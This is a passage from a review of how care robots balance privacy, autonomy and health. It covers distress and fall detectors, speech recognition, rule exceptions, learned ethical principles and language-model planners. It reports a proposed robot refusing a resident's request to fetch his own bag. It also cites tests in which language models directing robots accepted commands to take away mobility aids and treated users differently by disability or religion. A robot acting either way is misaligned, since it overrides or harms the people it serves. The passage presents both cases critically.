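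Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to about ten, roughly half of all alarms. The team could also have the robot check for distress only after it has refused a request, when distress is probably more common. If 10% of refused users were highly distressed, only a third of the original detector's alarms would be false.

Two common ways of judging detectors hide this problem. One is accuracy, the share of cases the detector gets right. In this example, a detector that never reported distress would be 99% accurate but useless. The other is to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. With 99 calm requests for each distressed one, this implicitly treats one missed case as being as bad as 99 false alarms.

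### Recognising distress and pain

The closest evidence on distress comes from studies of agitation in dementia, a form of emotional distress that can appear as restlessness, shouting or aggression. *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes* (Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues, 2025) used motion sensors, door sensors and sleep mats to monitor 63 people with dementia at home. Its model identified 71% of the weeks in which carers or participants had reported agitation, with a specificity of 75%. A weekly result might help a doctor, but a robot can't use it to judge whether someone is upset now.

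Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings*, analysed much shorter periods. Ten patients with severe dementia in a Canadian psychiatric hospital wore wristbands that recorded movement, heart rate and skin conductance, while cameras filmed the common areas. The best models were 98–99% accurate with the wristband data and 95% accurate with video. These results are promising, but ten patients are too few to show how well the system would work for other people.

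Pain is another possible sign that someone needs an exception, and people with severe dementia often cannot report it. Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, tested a specialised model on videos of 95 older adults, 48 of whom had severe dementia. Given one image of a face in pain and one of a face without pain, the model ranked the first higher about 78% of the time. It did no worse for people with dementia than for the others. But only 12.5% of the images showed pain, and averaged over different thresholds, about a third of the images the model flagged did.

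Taati and colleagues also used computer-generated faces to compare groups that are scarce in real data. The specialised model correctly ranked 73% of pairs of young faces and 66% of pairs of old faces. FaceReader, a commercial program, could not find a face in 6.8% of the images of older people and 1.2% of those of younger people. It failed on 11.4% of Black faces and 1.0% of white faces, and on almost 30% of Black faces in pain. Error rates for real faces may differ, but a robot that treats "no face found" as "no distress" would miss distress in some groups much more often than in others.

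Nursing homes already use an app called PainChek to assess residents who cannot describe their pain. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an established observation scale for 103 American residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Agreement was 93% for no pain but only 69% for mild pain. Two of the paper's five authors worked for the app's maker. A robot could not take over this assessment simply by running the app, because the AI looks for only nine facial signs and staff enter the other 33 (*Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*).

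### Detecting falls outside the laboratory

*A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* cites a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of over 99% in controlled tests, but such tests usually don't involve frail older people. *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026) explains that staging hard falls with them is unsafe, so many developers use scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins. These staged falls include too few slow collapses and faints.

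A fixed threshold can miss slow collapses. In *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection*, eight volunteers staged 80 falls, and the system detected 72. It did worst with two of the lighter volunteers, whose slow collapses sometimes registered only weakly on the floor sensors. Eight people are too few to show that body weight was the cause, but the result is a reason for engineers to test the threshold on frail users.

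*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) found much lower sensitivity for real falls. The study used ceiling cameras in residents' rooms at a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. Over 6,272 hours, six residents fell 74 times. The AI detected 53% of these falls, and 68% of those that happened after a software update, although the participants also changed at the time of the update. More than half of its alerts were false. Staff noticed only 28% of the falls, so the AI still detected many that they missed.

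The reported figures imply about 47 false alerts, or one every five or six days of monitoring. These residents fell unusually often, about once every three or four days. If the system produced false alerts at the same rate for someone who fell twice a year, it would produce about 66 false alerts a year and one or two correct ones.

Evidence from private homes also shows why percentages can mislead. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a system of wearable sensors and wireless beacons that had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 98% but still raised 0.65 false alarms a day, or four to five a week. *TaFall* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.00126% for a heat sensor in long-term home use. The number of false alarms this produces depends on how often the system makes a decision. At one decision per second, it would be about one a day.

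Missed falls can have serious consequences too. *HOMER* (2026) points out that someone who lies on the floor for a long time risks dehydration, hypothermia, pneumonia and pressure sores. These risks support a low threshold for checking on the user, but not necessarily for calling an ambulance.

### Hearing a yes or a no

Calinescu and colleagues use speech recognition to detect whether ALMI's user agrees to a call for help. Speech recognition works well for most people but is much less reliable for some who need a support robot.

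Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke or ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. They tested it on 124 new speakers, grouped by how poorly another recogniser, Whisper, had transcribed their speech. The table shows the percentage of characters that the trained recogniser got wrong in sentences that were not in its training data.

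| How hard the speaker is to understand | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Severe | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| Very severe | 51.9% | 30.6% |

The extra training helped the hardest-to-understand speakers most, but the system still got nearly a third of their characters wrong.

An error rate is also a poor measure of whether the robot understood the answer. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word but loses the meaning, while another produced "how to spell exercise", which has more errors but keeps it. If a user who has fallen says "don't call anyone" and the robot misses the first word, it will mistake the refusal for a request to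 call someone.

Recordings of the user's own voice might help. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the error rate was only 0.75% for sentences that the same person had already recorded for training. Among these speakers, the 30 whose speech the system recognized least accurately had error rates of about 6% on their own recorded sentences and 29% on new ones. The test and training recordings came from the same sessions, which probably made the results look better. Still, a user could record a few crucial phrases, such as "yes", "no" and "don't call", when the robot arrives.

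Even a perfect transcript does not establish assent. Someone with dementia may say "yes" out of habit to a question they have not followed, and a robot cannot judge their mental capacity just by hearing the word correctly.

### When the robot does not know

Sensors sometimes provide no information, for example when a blanket covers the user or a camera fails. The logic program for the curtain rule then treats the user as undressed, because it counts an unrecorded fact as false. If the user is calm, the robot keeps the curtains closed, which favours privacy over autonomy. A missing reading for distress also counts as "not distressed", which favours keeping the curtains closed.

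A programmer could reverse the default just by storing the opposite fact. The table shows what the robot does when a calm user asks for open curtains:

| Sensor reading | Program stores "dressed" | Program stores "undressed" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is dressed | Open | Open |
| The user is undressed | Keep closed | Keep closed |
| No reading | Keep closed | Open |

The two programs express the same English rule, but they protect different principles when the sensor fails. Storing "dressed" is safer for privacy, but it makes the robot tell a fully dressed user that the curtains must stay closed because the user is undressed. A more honest explanation would be that the robot cannot tell whether the user is dressed.

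Troquard and colleagues' logical formula behaves differently from their program. If nobody has established whether a calm user is dressed, the formula implies no obligation either to open the curtains or to keep them closed. If the user is known to be highly distressed, it requires the robot to open them whether or not the user is dressed. The formula shows when a missing fact matters, but it does not specify what the robot should do in that case.

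ALMI's repaired emergency rule favours health when information is missing, because a robot that detects no response must call for help. This is sensible after a fall, but if the robot failed to hear a conscious user refuse help, it would make the call against their wishes.

### Ask, wait or call somebody

Instead of treating missing information as false, a team can let a condition have three values: true, false and unknown. The rule then needs a separate response for the third value. For a calm user who asks for open curtains, it could be:

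```
dressed: true      → open the curtains
dressed: false     → keep them closed and explain
dressed: unknown   → ask the user whether they are dressed
```

"Unknown" can also cover uncertain scores. Bafaloukou and colleagues sorted their results into green for probably no agitation, amber for uncertain and red for probable agitation. On average, amber covered estimated probabilities between 32% and 78%. Sensitivity rose from 71% to 76% and specificity from 75% to 90%, but these figures leave out the amber weeks. The limits they set when choosing the thresholds allowed amber to cover up to 60% of all weeks. A robot with such a detector would make fewer mistakes because it would often make no decision, and someone would still have to deal with the uncertain cases.

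**Asking the user** gives them control and makes false alarms less harmful. In the illustrative example, the robot would ask 59 people whether they were upset, instead of acting on about 50 false alarms. But frequent questions become a burden, and users who are confused or hard to understand may be unable to give a usable answer. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* calls self-report the gold standard for assessing pain, but notes that people with dementia may find it hard.

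The robot can call a carer who knows the user and can notice things that a detector misses. But this takes time, and frequent false alarms may teach carers to ignore the robot. In a private home there may be nobody to call. If a remote carer needs video to judge the situation, the call also exposes an undressed user to another person.

A robot can combine these methods. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that starts a 60-second safety check when it sees signs of an emergency, such as closed eyes or a person lying down. The user can end the check by saying "okay" or pressing a button. Otherwise, the robot switches to emergency mode. The robot does not repeat the check during the same rest.

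In this design, the robot gets help if the person doesn't answer, which puts safety ahead of being left alone. This suits a suspected fall, but someone dozing on a sofa may not hear the question. The researchers suggest repeating the spoken prompt and taking into account whether the person is on a bed or sofa. With the curtains, the robot should wait if it gets no answer, since a short delay does little harm and it cannot undo an exposure.

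### The privacy cost of knowing

To keep the neighbours from seeing an undressed user, the robot may have to watch the user with a camera. Calinescu and colleagues note that a camera raises privacy concerns for bystanders as well as the user. The rule can therefore cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

Engineers can reduce this harm by discarding detail. Kamo and colleagues' system processed infrared and depth images inside the sensor and reduced each person to 18 body points. But the cameras ran 24 hours a day, and the researchers reviewed video of the residents to count falls. Badawi and colleagues blurred faces, recorded no sound and filmed only common areas. Relatives or other substitute decision-makers gave consent because the patients could not.

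These measures do not suit every rule. A stick figure can show that someone is lying on the floor, but not whether they are wearing clothes. Blurring faces and leaving out sound removes much of the evidence of distress, and a ban on bedroom cameras leaves out the room where people usually dress.

Sensors without cameras can also reveal a great deal. The radar in *Privacy-aware IoT Fall Detection Services For Aging in Place* (2025) records heart rate, breathing rate, distance and activity level. The equipment that Bafaloukou and colleagues used can show when someone sleeps badly or goes out. Some users may prefer such sensors to a camera, while others may mind them more because they produce a lasting record of the user's health and habits.

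The benefit of this monitoring also needs evidence. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* concludes that studies in hospitals and care homes do not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. Most detectors react only after a fall, but they could still be worthwhile if they bring help sooner. A user who is rarely alone would gain less from faster help and might reasonably refuse the monitoring.

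How much the robot must watch depends on the condition's role in the rule. A fall triggers a rule, so the robot has to watch for falls all the time. In the curtain rule, whether the user is undressed matters only after someone asks for the curtains to be opened, so the camera can stay off until then. The robot could then take one image, store only "dressed", "undressed" or "unknown", and delete the image. It could also avoid taking an image by asking the user or checking which garments it has already put on them.

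The exception for distress is harder to justify on these grounds. It requires the robot to analyse the user's face, voice or body, which may carry a legal duty of disclosure, and most of its alarms may still be false. A team could replace it with a condition that is easier to sense: the user repeats the request after hearing why the curtains are closed. The robot would then need to understand only a short phrase, which the user could record in advance. Users could also waive their own privacy without first becoming upset. For users who cannot repeat a request, the team might keep distress as a reason to call a carer, since a false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary visit rather than expose the user.

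## Can the balance be calculated, learned or adjusted to the user instead?

People who write a rule with exceptions settle the balance between principles before the robot meets its user. Other researchers have robots calculate the balance from scores, learn it from ethicists' verdicts, work it out in conversation or leave it to a language model. Several of them have used the same test case, in which a user has not taken a prescribed medicine and the robot can remind the user again, wait, or report the missed dose to a carer.

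For comparison, a SLEEC rule for this case might be:

```
when a dose is missed, remind the user
unless the user refuses it,
    in which case wait and record the refusal
unless the user refuses it and missing it is dangerous,
    in which case report it to a carer
```

The last exception repeats the condition about refusal so that both readings of "unless" give the same result.

### Scoring the duties

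The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare", a program for this case. By 2010 they had installed its principle on Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot. According to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010), the principle determines how often the robot reminds someone and when it notifies an overseer, such as a doctor.

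EthEl weighs three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The overseer enters the greatest harm and the greatest loss of benefit that missing the medicine could cause, and how long each would take to develop. A blog post, *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), quotes the Andersons' explanation that the robot recalculates its duty levels as time passes. EthEl notifies the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit.

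Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm from missing a medicine grows steadily to 2 points over eight hours, and that the robot reports the missed dose when the harm reaches 1 point. The robot then waits four hours. If the harm from missing another medicine grows steadily to 2 points in two hours, the robot waits only one. A single principle produces a different deadline for each medicine, whereas a SLEEC rule would need someone to have already defined a condition such as "dangerous".

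A later version of the robot weighs seven duties. Slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017) give scores for each possible action at one moment. A score is positive if the action satisfies a duty and negative if it violates the duty.

| Duty | Remind | Notify | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Maintain readiness | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm to the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
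| Maximise good to the patient | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reminding scores better than notifying on commitments and autonomy and slightly worse on readiness. The robot's principle selects reminding over notifying and four other actions. Reminding and notifying both score zero for harm, so at this moment only readiness favours notifying, the more intrusive action. Much of the moral judgement lies in the scores. For example, a patient who has asked the robot to keep her daughter informed would reasonably object that notifying does not violate her autonomy at all.

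### Learning a principle from verdicts

The robot still needs a way to determine which differences matter most. The simple method of adding them up with fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact, as the Andersons proved in earlier work. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) instead presents a program that learns a principle from ethicists' verdicts. The program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that looks for general rules covering every positive example and no negative one.

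The learned principle is a list of clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference for one or more duties, and one action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The paper demonstrates the method on a car that can take control from its driver:

1. A driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the new lane is clear. The ethicists' verdict is that the car should not take control. Leaving the driver in control scores 2 points higher on autonomy and the same on everything else. The program starts with a principle that accepts every comparison, then raises the minimums until it rejects the opposite verdict. The result is a clause requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1.
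2. Another driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Here the car should take control, which scores 2 points higher on staying in the lane and 2 points lower on autonomy. The existing clause would reject this verdict, so the program adds a second clause that accepts any action at least 1 point better at staying in the lane. It also tightens the first clause, which now rejects actions that are much worse at staying in the lane.

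In the medicine case, ethicists might first decide that the robot should accept the refusal of a vitamin tablet, and then that it should report the refusal of insulin. The second verdict would lead the program to add a clause about harm.

GenEth also detects contradictory verdicts. If the ethicists want different actions in two cases with identical scores, they must name a feature that separates the cases or use a finer scale. For example, an ethicist who accepts one refusal of antibiotics and rejects another might realise that the second patient was confused. This check is useful for finding missing exceptions, whatever software the robot eventually runs.

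A principle can fit every verdict it was learned from and still give bad answers in new cases. From six driving cases, GenEth produced a principle with five clauses. One clause favors the action that better keeps the car in its lane, and another favors the action that better prevents harm to people. Suppose the car can either stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian or leave the lane and miss them. Each action satisfies one of these clauses, so the principle, read literally, treats the two as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and that more cases would refine the principle.

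To test GenEth's principles, five ethicists each answered 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers (85%). The program had learned from about 60% of the dilemmas, so the test provides less evidence about new situations than the 88% figure suggests.

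In every dilemma, most of the ethicists agreed with the program. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the refusal. The Andersons think machines are unlikely to work in this area because it is too ethically sensitive. But a robot faces nearly the same question whenever it has to decide whether to ask again after a user refuses a medicine.

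Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to eldercare in a simulated robot and a real one. The approach's explanations are a strength because the software can trace a decision to a clause, and the clause to the ethicists' verdicts behind it.

### A robot with an adjustable character

One set of verdicts may not suit every care home. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a medication robot with an adjustable "character". Virtue ethics judges actions by the character they express and holds that people learn to act well by observing good examples. The robot's character consists of three settings: concern for autonomy, concern for well-being and willingness to take risks. An elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience supplied the examples by giving opinions on specific cases.

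By default, the robot obeys the resident and reports them if they acknowledge a reminder but do not take the medicine. It may break a rule only if the practitioner's opinions on the most similar cases support this and the result fits the robot's character. Ramanayake and Nallur simulated a resident who repeatedly snoozes the reminder and then acknowledges it without taking the medicine. They varied the medicine's importance and the number of doses already missed.

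| Medicine | Earlier missed doses | Autonomy, cautious | Autonomy, takes risks | Moderate | Well-being, takes risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact | 0 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then reports |
| Medium impact | 0 | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once |
| Low impact | 2 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
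| Medium impact | 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| High impact | 0 or 2 | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

"At once" means as soon as the robot finds that the resident has acknowledged a reminder without taking the medicine. The settings changed the outcome in only three of the six cases. In the other three, the practitioner's opinion matched the reporting rule, so even the robots that favoured autonomy reported the resident.

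The moderate robot did worst when the medicine had little impact and the resident had already missed two doses. The practitioner would have recorded the refusal. The robot rejected recording because it reduced well-being too much, and reporting because it reduced autonomy too much, so it kept reminding the resident. One of the two ethicists who assessed the simulations rated this behaviour 2 out of 5, the lowest of all 48 ratings. A moderate setting therefore does not guarantee moderate behaviour, since endless reminders may bother a resident more than recording or reporting the refusal would.

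The other ratings ranged from 3 to 5, but they partly measure whether each robot acted in character. When the resident had missed two doses of a medium-impact medicine, all four robots did the same thing, yet the second ethicist rated the two autonomy-focused robots 3 and the well-being robot 5. Asked why, the ethicist said robots with such extreme characters should have put autonomy first, even against the expert's opinion.

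The calculations also contain judgements that a care home choosing a character would not see. Reporting lowers the autonomy score by 0.7 points. Each reminder after the first lowers it by 0.1 points more than the one before, so the seventh follow-up lowers it as much as a report. The software also treats a resident who acknowledges a reminder but takes nothing as having chosen to skip the dose. A resident with dementia might say "OK" and then forget, and would need more help, but the robot cannot distinguish this from a deliberate choice.

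Ramanayake and Nallur point out that three settings cannot produce every combination of behaviours a care home might want. A team can write a missing combination as exceptions if the robot can detect the relevant conditions, but the care home would then have to write and check rules instead of choosing from a short list of characters.

### Refusing a request and explaining why

A robot cannot tell from scores and settings why someone refuses a medicine, but it might find out by talking with them. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) propose a robot that reasons about a user's intentions before deciding whether to obey. The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dogs, which learn to ignore unsafe commands.

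Their example is Mohammed, a care home resident with respiratory problems and depression. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes. The home forbids smoking. The robot works through five steps:

1. **Global objectives:** it must protect Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. **Local objectives:** Mohammed wants to relax.
3. **Plan recognition:** the robot offers him chewing gum that is already in the room. When he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
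4. **Consistency check:** smoking could worsen his breathing, but a refusal could worsen his depression.
5. **Mediation:** the robot refuses, explains that it cannot fetch the bag, and suggests meditation, gum or talking to a nurse.

The robot would give a visitor a shorter refusal that only mentions the smoking ban.

The inference in the third step is weak. Mohammed's insistence shows that he does not want gum, but he would insist just as much if he wanted his phone. Paster and colleagues raise this possibility and admit they assume that he shares the robot's goal of protecting his health. The bag belongs to him, and the home's ban covers only smoking. The robot could bring him the bag and remind him of the ban, which would respect both his property and the rule.

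The explanation may also mislead him. If the robot refuses because of his lungs but mentions only the ban, he cannot dispute the real reason. He might have a good reply, for example that he has switched to nicotine patches and keeps them in the bag.

The same five steps could work better with medicine. A user who refuses a tablet may feel sick, want to eat first or believe it causes dizziness. Once the robot has identified the reason, it can suggest taking the tablet after lunch or offer to call a pharmacist, and the conflict may disappear. Paster and colleagues planned to test their proposal in simulations and games but had not built the robot.

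### Who resolves the conflict?

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025), on SLEEC rules for this case, also describes its method as interaction. However, the interaction takes place mainly before the robot meets the user. Stakeholders choose which principle should prevail, and the robot only carries out their choice.

They organise the choice with a decision ladder, a diagram psychologists use to break a decision into steps. One side leads up from an alert, such as a medication timer, to a diagnosis of the situation. The top is for comparing the options with the system's goals, and the other side leads down to the robot's tasks. They also recommend John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Stakeholders would then have to consider that they might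 be the patient whose refusal the robot overrides.

The example produces four rules:

| Medicine | Situation | Response to a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High urgency | Give the medicine and call support immediately |
| Critical | Moderate or low urgency | Wait two hours, then give it and call support |
| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals | Do not give it, and count the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Call support and restart the count |

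The rules for critical medicine include no check of whether the user has mental capacity, so the robot could give insulin to an informed adult who refuses it, which a nurse may not do. Under a safer rule, the robot would explain the danger and call a human, who can assess capacity and talk to the user. Townsend and colleagues do warn that a minor harm may matter less than a grave infringement of autonomy. They devised their example themselves and leave interviews with stakeholders to future work.

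The formal version of the rules also differs from the English one. The English rules allow a two-hour delay for moderate urgency, but the exception in the code covers only urgency below medium, so a medicine of medium urgency falls under the one-minute deadline. The code also lets the robot act at any time within the two hours instead of making it wait until they have passed. The robot could therefore return with the tablet after a minute to a patient who had been promised time to reconsider.

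### What should a user be able to change?

Settling conflicts between principles in advance will suit some users badly, so researchers also want robots to adapt once they are in use. In the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen argues that care robots should adjust to each person's values, but only within limits that designers set beforehand. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that their separate enforcer allows this customisation without changes to the robot's core program.

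Users may also value being able to adjust the robot for its own sake. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) examines how a household robot's autonomy affects its user's sense of control. It cites earlier findings that people's sense of control can weaken as a machine becomes more autonomous, and that they prefer a more autonomous robot for simple tasks than for complex ones.

Some settings are safer to hand over than others. A reasonable division for the medicine case would be:

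| Setting | Who should be able to change it |
|---|---|
| Time and wording of reminders, within the doctor's instructions | The user |
| Number of reminders after a refusal | The user, within a range that the team has checked |
| Whether the robot reports refusals, and to whom | A user with capacity, once someone has explained the risk |
| Response when the user is unconscious | The user in advance, with a doctor or carer confirming the instruction |
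| Rules that protect other people, such as calls during a fire | Not the user alone |

The third row is the most contentious. Refusals are private health information, so a user with capacity has a strong claim to control who receives it. But someone might switch off reporting while confused by an infection, and the robot cannot assess capacity. The robot could read the change back to the user, delay it for a day and, if the medicine is critical, ask a person to confirm it. A relative should not be able to turn reporting on secretly, even if they bought the robot.

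Several people may also share a robot and disagree about what it should do. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) describes a doctoral project that uses gradual argumentation, in which software gives each argument a strength that supporting arguments raise and opposing arguments lower. Civit wants users to be able to contest the result. The method could record a daughter's reasons for wanting reports on her father alongside his reasons for refusing them, but it needs a separate principle to establish that he has the right to control his medical information.

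A proof that the rules don't conflict applies only to the rules the software checked, so it may not hold after a rule is changed. Suppose the team's rules allow three reminders, 30 minutes apart. The robot may report a missed dose only after the last reminder, but must report it within two hours if missing it is dangerous. The last reminder comes after 60 minutes, which leaves an hour for the report. If the user raises the limit to six reminders, the last one comes after 150 minutes, and the robot can no longer obey both reporting rules.

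The team can avoid this by checking every permitted combination in advance. Three settings with four values each give 64 combinations. The slowest check in the whole-set tests by Feng and colleagues took 46 seconds, and at that speed all 64 would take about 49 minutes. Checking a design as complex as the dressing robot's against the rules would take about 14 minutes per combination, or about 15 hours in total. Either would be feasible before the robot goes on sale, but each further setting with four values would quadruple the time.

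A new exception that the user states in their own words is harder to accommodate. For example, the robot can follow "Don't remind me when my sister is here" only if it can recognise the sister, which may raise a new privacy concern. The team would then have to return to the stages in which people identify concerns and capabilities.

*Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents* (Partis, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of change for agents that adapt their sequence of tasks while running. Calinescu and colleagues cite it as a step from fixed rule sets towards agents that update their behaviour when they receive new information about norms. They still consider it an open problem to do this while keeping the guarantees from earlier checks. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus argue in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) that research on planning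 with norms has ignored how norms change.

### Robots directed by language models

A language model could interpret the request about the sister without a new rule. Developers increasingly use such models to interpret instructions and plan a robot's actions. They can guide the model with a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. The model checks each proposed action against the list and rejects any that violate a principle.

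In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used software to write such constitutions. Their method generates dangerous situations from images and hospital injury reports, derives rules from those situations, and then amends the rules to add nuance, much as "unless" clauses do. The accompanying ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can tell desirable robot behaviour from undesirable. With the best generated constitution, answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, a better result than with constitutions written by people or with none.

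That is strong evidence that written principles can improve a model's judgement, and newer models would probably score higher. But a benchmark based largely on injuries is weak evidence about the medicine case, in which the robot may respect a choice that leads to harm. A constitution might require the robot to keep health information private unless somebody is in danger. The model would then have to decide whether a missed antibiotic counts as danger, and its answer might depend on how the user phrased the refusal.

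*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models would direct robots when given personal details about users or harmful commands. The models treated people differently according to characteristics such as disability, nationality and religion. They also accepted dangerous commands, including one to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how often current ones make these mistakes.

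The method is still useful for any care robot. A team could repeatedly test the robot on the same scenario, in which a user refuses a tablet, changing only the user's religion, accent or psychiatric diagnosis, and count how often the robot reports the refusal. A robot that reports people with a psychiatric diagnosis sooner, for no medical reason, gives them less autonomy than other users. A SLEEC rule that never mentions diagnosis cannot directly discriminate in this way, although the robot's speech recognition may still fail more often for some groups.

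Developers can also limit which actions the model can take, regardless of its output. Berlinger et al. (2026) discuss ElliQ, a companion robot that can track medicines and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell, but cannot access financial data, even on request. Such a limit is easier to verify than an instruction not to misuse the data. It works less well for reporting missed doses, because the robot needs to report some of them but should not report others.

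Another option is to place explicit rules around a learned planner. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) combines a logic of defeasible obligations with a world model, a program that predicts the results of a robot's actions. The predictions supply facts for the legal rules, which then restrict the robot's movements. The paper assumes that norms will conflict and be violated, so its design focuses on handling these cases. A robot that gives medicine reminders could use the world model to predict that speaking one aloud would reveal the prescription to a visitor.

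### The medicine case compared

The approaches differ in how they handle new facts that the robot's designers did not foresee. Suppose the user says that a pharmacist phoned this morning and told her to stop taking the tablets.

Under the SLEEC rule, the robot hears a refusal and records it or, if the medicine is on the dangerous list, reports it to a carer, who can phone the pharmacist. This outcome is acceptable because the rule's last exception refers the case to a human. EthEl would keep calculating harm from the doctor's original figures and eventually notify the overseer, perhaps after several pointless reminders. The cautious autonomy-focused robot might keep reminding her indefinitely if the medicine had little impact.

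A language model could understand what she said and offer to call the pharmacist. It could also believe her when she is mistaken, for example if she has dementia and is remembering a call from last year. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of* (2025) outlines how an agent might handle such a case: recognise that the conflict is new, identify its type, look for relevant information, choose a response and monitor whether it works. Looking for information is the most useful step here, since one call to the pharmacist would settle the matter.

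| Approach | Predictability | Unforeseen cases | Explanation | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit exceptions | High, if the robot senses the conditions correctly | Applies the nearest existing clause | Names the clause and the team's reasons for it | Software can search for conflicts and listed concerns |
| Principle learned from verdicts | High once learned, but new scores can give odd results | Extends to any case that people can score | Traces a decision to a clause and to past verdicts | People can inspect the clauses and test new cases |
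| Adjustable character | Moderate, since settings, rules and opinions interact | Uses opinions on similar cases | Names the character setting and the cases it used | Mainly simulation |
| Conversation with the user | Depends on how the robot infers intentions | Good if the user can explain the problem | Good if the stated reason is the real one | Hard, because conversations vary so much |
| Language model with a constitution | Lower, since wording can change the answer | Broadest | Fluent, but may not reflect what caused the decision | Benchmarks and repeated tests, not proof |

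Explicit exceptions are the best choice for deciding whether to report a missed dose. The decision affects privacy and health, the relevant conditions are few, and users should be able to know in advance what will make the robot contact somebody. Language models are better at finding out why the user has not taken the medicine, the task at which written rules do worst.

A robot could use both a language model and written rules. The model would sort the user's answer into a short list of conditions, such as "forgot", "refuses", "feels ill", "says the prescription has changed" and "unclear". A written rule would then determine the response, and the team could check that rule for every condition. For "says the prescription has changed", the robot would stop reminding the user and ask a pharmacist or carer to confirm. The model could still misclassify an answer, so the team would need to test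 it on the speech of people like the intended users, including those with dementia.
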